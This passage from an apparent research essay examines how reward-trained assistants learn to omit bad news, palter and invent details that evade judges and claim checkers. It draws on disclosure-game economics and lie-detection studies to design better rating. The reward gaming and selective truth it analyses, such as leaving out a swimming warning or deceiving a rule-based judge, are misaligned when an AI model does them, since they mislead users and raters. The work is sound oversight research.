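Baldo and colleagues describe the penalties found in this second Dynalize run as mostly different from the first set. But the penalty for stacked questions reappeared under the same name, and several others, including those for long restatements and unrequested clinical explanations, closely resemble earlier ones. So the retraining didn't fully remove even the faults it targeted.

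One new penalty applied to replies so short that they seemed dismissive, such as "Night." Many of the original penalties had discouraged long replies, so these short replies may have been an overcorrection. Continued revision can address problems like this, which earlier penalties may have caused.

Without Dynalize, quality also declined in longer conversations, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. Some of the same faults appeared, even though the reward model was given the policy's earlier replies and might have penalized the repetition.

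### Catching invented details and omissions

Dynalize finds faults that recur across answers, but a judge must be able to apply each of its rules using only one reply and the conversation before it. Such rules are much better at catching a phrase like "Okay" than a false or missing fact.

Invented details at least appear in the text, where a judge can look for them. If the watch assistant often cited precise trial results, the proposer could write a rule that penalizes exact figures given without a source. The judge could apply that rule without knowing whether any trial took place. But the rule would also penalize genuine figures given without a source, and the policy could avoid the penalty by inventing one. To tell genuine figures from invented ones, the judge needs access to the evidence, which a new rule doesn't provide.

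Omissions are harder to catch, because a reply that gives only the 30-metre rating breaks no obvious rule. A proposer might still notice the problem by comparing answers to the same question, if those with the swimming warning scored lower. But Dynalize shows it only two of the 16 answers to each prompt. If four of the 16 include the warning, there is a 40% chance that exactly one of the two shown includes it. If only one does, the chance is 12.5%, and if none does, comparing answers can't reveal the omission.

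After noticing the pattern, the proposer would still have to turn it into a suitable rule. A rule like "Leaves out an important limitation" is too vague for a judge without the manual, while "Must say that the 30-metre rating excludes swimming" is clear but applies to only one product. A developer could combine the approaches by giving the proposer the manuals and letting it write a separate criterion for each prompt. Nobody seems to have tested this against selective truth.

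The judge would also have to apply the rule reliably. Suppose it detects a fraction $q$ of real omissions and raises false alarms on a fraction $p$ of complete answers. With Dynalize's penalty of 0.5, leaving out the fact lowers the expected reward by only

$$0.5(q-p)$$

compared with including it. The single-prompt method that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes had $q = 0.369$ and $p = 0.062$, which gives about 0.15. An omission that raised the reward model's score by more than that would still be worthwhile for the policy. These numbers come from different tasks and serve only as an illustration. Fu and colleagues also found that omissions were harder to detect when there were fewer of them, which is discouraging for an answer that lacks only one crucial warning.

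Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's prompt specifically to counter the deception they had found, but the judge still failed to detect it. So Dynalize's success with stock phrases may not carry over to outputs that persuade the judge that they comply with the rules.

People with access to the source may be better at finding the missing rules. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught objective errors, which the judge models did not do. During training, developers could have experts check a sample of answers against the sources and add the omissions they find to the list of criteria. That would cost more than having a model propose the rules, but a few expert reviews could supply rules for many later training steps.

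## Senders who may say only true things: disclosure games and research on human liars

Even without the source, a rater can learn something from an omission by asking why the answer leaves a fact out. Economists have studied such inferences with models of a seller who can't lie but may stay silent, as if facing a claim checker that catches every false statement but ignores omissions. In the simplest models, buyers still learn the whole truth, provided they know what the seller could have told them.

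### Why silence gives a seller away

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The seller knows the number and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, so sellers with products above 50 would gain by disclosing. The undisclosed products would then average 25, so sellers with products between 25 and 50 would gain by disclosing too. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and this "unraveling" stops only when buyers take silence to mean 0.

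No higher stopping point is stable. If every seller below some threshold $T$ stays silent, buyers pay $T/2$, and a seller just below $T$ would earn nearly twice as much by speaking.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that this happens even when a single seller has no competitor to reveal what it leaves out. In his example, a box holds up to 100 apples, and the label may be vague but not false. Buyers who read "at least six apples" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a shopper who knows that the manual covers swimming, and that the assistant has read it, should take "It has a 30-metre rating" as a no.

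The result covers only statements that a third party can check easily. Grossman excludes a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" because it is too vague to verify. If sellers can guarantee their statements, buyers should treat a statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. A claim checker can follow the same rule by giving no credit for claims it can't settle.

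Some qualities, such as how well a car is built, are too hard to describe or check. For these, Grossman proposes a warranty against something buyers can easily observe, such as a breakdown. Buyers then distrust any seller who offers less than full cover. Hindsight feedback, described earlier, is similar because the assistant's reward depends on how the purchase turns out.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so his best strategy is to disclose everything. Milgrom points out that this requires a strong assumption, that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts about the product.

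He also considered buyers who can take in only $k$ of the $N$ facts. The salesman then reports the $k$ most favourable ones, and buyers assume that each remaining fact is no better than the worst one he reported. Suppose a product has ten independent features, each equally likely to have any score from 0 to 100, and its quality is the average of those scores. The salesman reports scores of 95, 80 and 70.

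| How buyers treat the seven missing scores | Estimated quality |
|---|---|
| Like the three reported scores | 81.7 |
| Like an average feature, at 50 | 59.5 |
| Somewhere between 0 and 70, so 35 on average | 49.0 |

A neutral rewrite would keep all three scores, and a claim check would pass them. Only buyers who make the third inference adjust for how the salesman chose the scores. An assistant's short answers to shoppers are closer to this version of the game than to the one with full disclosure, because nobody expects an assistant to repeat everything in the manual.

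### When buyers can't tell whether evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not change their firms' future earnings. Smith sets out the resulting model in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. With probability $p$, the manager has no information and can't prove it. Investors who hear nothing therefore can't tell an uninformed manager from one with bad news, so a manager can hide bad news by staying silent.

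In the example with quality from 0 to 100, let $p$ be one half and suppose that informed sellers below $T$ stay silent. For every 100 sellers, 50 have no evidence, and their products average 50. Another $T/2$ sellers have evidence but hide it, and their products average $T/2$. The buyers' estimate after silence is therefore

$$\frac{50 \cdot 50 + \frac{T}{2}\cdot\frac{T}{2}}{50 + \frac{T}{2}} = \frac{10{,}000 + T^2}{200 + 2T}$$

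A seller exactly at the threshold must earn the same from speaking as from staying silent, so this estimate has to equal $T$. That gives

$$T^2 + 200T - 10{,}000 = 0, \qquad T = 100(\sqrt{2}-1) \approx 41.4$$

Informed sellers whose products are worth less than about 41 therefore stay silent. Their products are worth only 20.7 on average, but buyers value them at 41.4. Honest sellers with no evidence lose money as a result, because their products are worth 50 on average and buyers value those at 41.4 too.

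The same steps for any $p$ give $T = 100\sqrt{p}/(1+\sqrt{p})$, and a little doubt turns out to protect many bad sellers:

| Chance that a seller has no evidence | Informed sellers who stay silent |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 1% | Those below 9.1 |
| 10% | Those below 24.0 |
| 50% | Those below 41.4 |
| 90% | Those below 48.7 |

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive test. Likewise, an assistant that doesn't mention swimming may have read the exclusion in the manual or never seen the manual.

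Disclosure can also fail because it is costly. Smith presents a model in which a seller speaks only if the gain covers a cost $c$, so the threshold satisfies $T - c = T/2$, or $T = 2c$. If $c$ is 10 points, every seller below 20 stays silent, even though buyers know that the evidence exists. A length penalty similarly penalizes each added warning. Buyers who understood the penalty would be right to judge silence less harshly.

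### Are people sceptical enough?

In these models, buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory with a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

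The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their own stated beliefs, so their failure came at least partly from what they believed about silence.

A few trusting buyers are enough to protect the worst sellers. Suppose that every seller has evidence, a share $\lambda$ of buyers always read silence as 50, and the rest know which sellers stay silent. If the price is the buyers' average estimate, the threshold satisfies

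$$T = 50\lambda + (1-\lambda)\frac{T}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{100\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With one trusting buyer in five, sellers below 16.7 stay silent. With one in two, the threshold rises to 33.3.

Jin and colleagues' finding about feedback matters for rating because raters seldom learn what an answer left out. Showing them the omitted facts after each judgement might make them more sceptical of the next answer. But the laboratory game was far simpler than a conversation about a watch, and its receivers knew that the sender had a stake in their decision. Raters who think of an assistant as neutral may be even more trusting than those receivers.

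### Choosing what to check

The sellers discussed so far could not lie, but most raters lack the time to check every claim. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who can check only one of two facts. In one example, an employer wants to hire a worker only if the worker's average performance in two earlier jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one former employer. The worker wants the job either way and can say anything.

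Suppose that the worker's performance in each job is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the worker deserves to be hired if the two numbers add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores the worker's claims, checks only the first job and hires if its score is at least a half makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. An employer who asks for both scores and then checks one at random does no better. This employer never turns away a deserving worker, but an undeserving one can tell the truth about one job, exaggerate the other and escape detection half the time.

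The best rule is to ask for one job with a score of at least two-thirds, and to check that one. This cuts the error rate to a sixth, made up of three equal parts:

- Workers with a high score in the first job and a very low one in the second, who get the job undeservedly (1/18).
- The same with the jobs reversed (1/18).
- Workers with two decent scores, neither of which reaches two-thirds, who miss out undeservedly (1/18).

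The worker's choice of what to show is therefore useful, but only because the employer demands a higher score than they would for a job chosen at random. A rater who lets an assistant pick its best evidence should likewise ask for stronger evidence.

Glazer and Rubinstein also prove a limit on what any such rule can achieve. Suppose one worker did well in both jobs and should be hired, while two others each did well in only one and should not be. Whatever the first worker says, and whichever job the employer then checks, one of the other two could have said the same and passed. The chances of a wrong decision about these three workers must therefore add up to at least 1. Checking a single fact more carefully can't remove the error, because the right decision depends on both jobs and the employer checks only one.

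Random checks become valuable when the decision depends on how two facts relate. In another of their examples, a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other, and a judge can investigate only one of them. Neither testimony means much alone. If each could take ten equally likely forms, there are 100 combinations. If the judge has the lawyer state both testimonies and then checks one at random, the judge makes an average of 5 wrong decisions across the 100 combinations. Any rule that doesn't use chance leads to at least 9.

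Paltering is a similar case, but the random rule works only if the speaker has to commit to both facts before the check. An assistant that had to state the watch's rating and whether it covers swimming could lie about the second, but a random check might catch the lie. If the assistant may leave the second fact out, it makes no claim about swimming that a check could test.

*Checking Cheap Talk* (2025) extends the idea to a product with many attributes, of which the buyer can check one. In the outcomes it constructs, the seller names the $k$ best attributes without ranking them, and the buyer checks one of those and buys only if it is good. The buyer learns less from a passed check when the list is shorter. Suppose there are ten attributes, each with an even chance of being good. If the seller names only one, it passes 99.9% of the time, because it fails only when all ten are bad. If the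 seller names five, a random pick from the list passes about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick from all ten. A rater who spot-checks the claim an answer emphasizes most will therefore learn very little about the rest.

Training gives developers a tool that Glazer and Rubinstein's listener lacks. Their speaker loses nothing by lying, beyond the rejection that honesty would have brought anyway. A reward can punish a false claim more heavily than leaving the claim out. Suppose a false claim adds $g$ to the reward if nobody checks it and subtracts $c$ if a checker catches it. When a fraction $q$ of claims get a reliable check, lying doesn't pay if

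$$qc > (1-q)g$$

Checking one claim in ten is enough to deter false claims if the penalty for a caught one is more than nine times the gain from an unchecked one. This could make slow, careful checking practical in training, although a checker that wrongly rejects true claims would also train the policy to avoid stating them.

### Where people put their false claims

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, ran a version of Glazer and Rubinstein's game with people. The sender held two numbers from 1 to 9 and reported both, truthfully or not. The receiver saw one of the true numbers and decided whether to accept. The receiver should accept only if the two numbers added up to at least 11, but the sender always wanted the receiver to accept. In one treatment the receiver chose which number to see, and in the other the sender chose.

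When senders chose which number to reveal, they typically revealed the higher one and inflated the lower one. They usually inflated the lower number when receivers chose, too. An assistant does much the same when it cites a real water-resistance rating next to an invented pool trial.

In theory, the best the receiver can achieve is to accept whenever at least one number is 7 or more, which is the wrong decision for 15 of the 81 possible pairs. Real receivers did worse than this. They chose what to check somewhat erratically, so they saw the higher number less often than they should have. They earned about the same whether they or the sender chose what to check, which suggests that letting the sender choose did them little harm.

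Some senders admitted that their numbers were too low, so the rule that would have earned receivers the most also used the senders' reports. Receivers following it would have benefited from honest admissions and still been hard to exploit. An assistant may also volunteer a limitation, and a protocol that ignores such admissions loses information.

Psychologists have used the same tendency to detect lies. Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher developed the verifiability approach, which assumes that liars want to give details because detailed accounts are more believable, but risk being caught if an investigator checks them. It predicts that liars will prefer details nobody can check, such as a private conversation, over a card payment or a named witness. Investigators therefore count the checkable details and treat a shortage of them as a sign of lying.

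Telling speakers in advance that someone will check their details is meant to widen the difference in checkable detail between honest people and liars, because honest people can add such details more easily. The size of the difference varies across studies, and it describes groups of statements better than any single one. For example, an honest person who spent the evening alone may have no checkable details to offer.

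The approach suggests that a claim-by-claim score should record how much of an answer is checkable in principle, as well as how much is supported. A policy that moved from invented events to vague reassurance would keep its precision, but its checkable detail would fall. The comparison with people is loose, however, because liars avoid checkable details for fear of exposure, while a policy avoids them only if training has penalized them. The Old Bailey prosecutors freely invented checkable details because their juror couldn't check them.

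People also mislead others with checkable truths, a practice called paltering. In experiments published in 2017, Todd Rogers and colleagues found that paltering was common in negotiation and that many negotiators preferred it to outright lying. Negotiators who paltered tended to defend themselves by saying their statements were true, while the people they misled judged them by the false impression they had left. Paltering could win a better deal than candour, but it also made deadlock more likely and damaged the negotiator's reputation when it was discovered.

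Those risks discourage a human negotiator who expects to meet the same people again. A policy rated on one answer at a time doesn't face them unless the rating comes after the user discovers the omission. A claim checker applies the palterer's standard of honesty, but a reference evaluation should apply the standard of the person being misled.

### What carries over to rated answers

The most useful lesson for rating is that omissions are easier to interpret when the rater knows what the answer could have said. In Dye's model, how much the sender can hide depends on $p$, the chance that the sender has no evidence, and developers can often control $p$ in training. If they put the manual in the policy's prompt and tell the rater so, the assistant can't plausibly claim ignorance, and the rater can treat a missing answer about swimming as a no. A rater who doesn't know what the policy had seen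 must allow for honest ignorance, and the table above shows how much a sender can hide even when $p$ is small.

A rater who always assumes the worst will punish honest ignorance as severely as concealment. A policy that really has no evidence may then start inventing it, as the prosecutors did for the stubborn juror. To prevent this, the rater would need to accept "The manual doesn't specify this" as an answer, and a checker with the manual would have to confirm it.

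Treating every unmentioned fact as bad news would also encourage very long answers, much as the medical rubrics did. The rater therefore needs a list of the facts that matter to the question, like the ones described earlier.

In the economic models, the sender also wants the receiver to think well of the product. This assumption fits an assistant whose raters reward good news, as the simulated shoppers did. It fits less well when the rater wants a correct answer and is as happy to hear that the watch isn't safe for swimming as that it is.

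A trained policy can learn to omit bad news because such answers earn more reward, without reasoning as a seller would about what the rater will infer. Even if a clever rater would see through the omission, the policy won't start disclosing unless its actual scores penalize silence.

A fixed reward model may never learn to treat silence as a sign of low quality. Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the starting policy sometimes omits it for unrelated reasons, such as lack of space. A reward model that learns true average quality from those answers will score a product at 50 when its quality is omitted. Training against that model teaches the policy to disclose qualities above 50 and hide the rest. The products with hidden quality now average 25, but the reward model still scores them at 50, so unraveling never begins.

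If developers refit the reward model on the policy's new answers, with labels from someone who knows the true quality, it will learn to score silence at 25. The next round of training moves the threshold to 25, and each further round of refitting and training halves it. After four refits, only products below about 3 would remain hidden. In this idealized example, repeated training leads to the disclosure that strategic reasoning produces in Grossman's model. If the labels came from raters who never learn the true quality, refitting would only reproduce their overly generous scores for silence.
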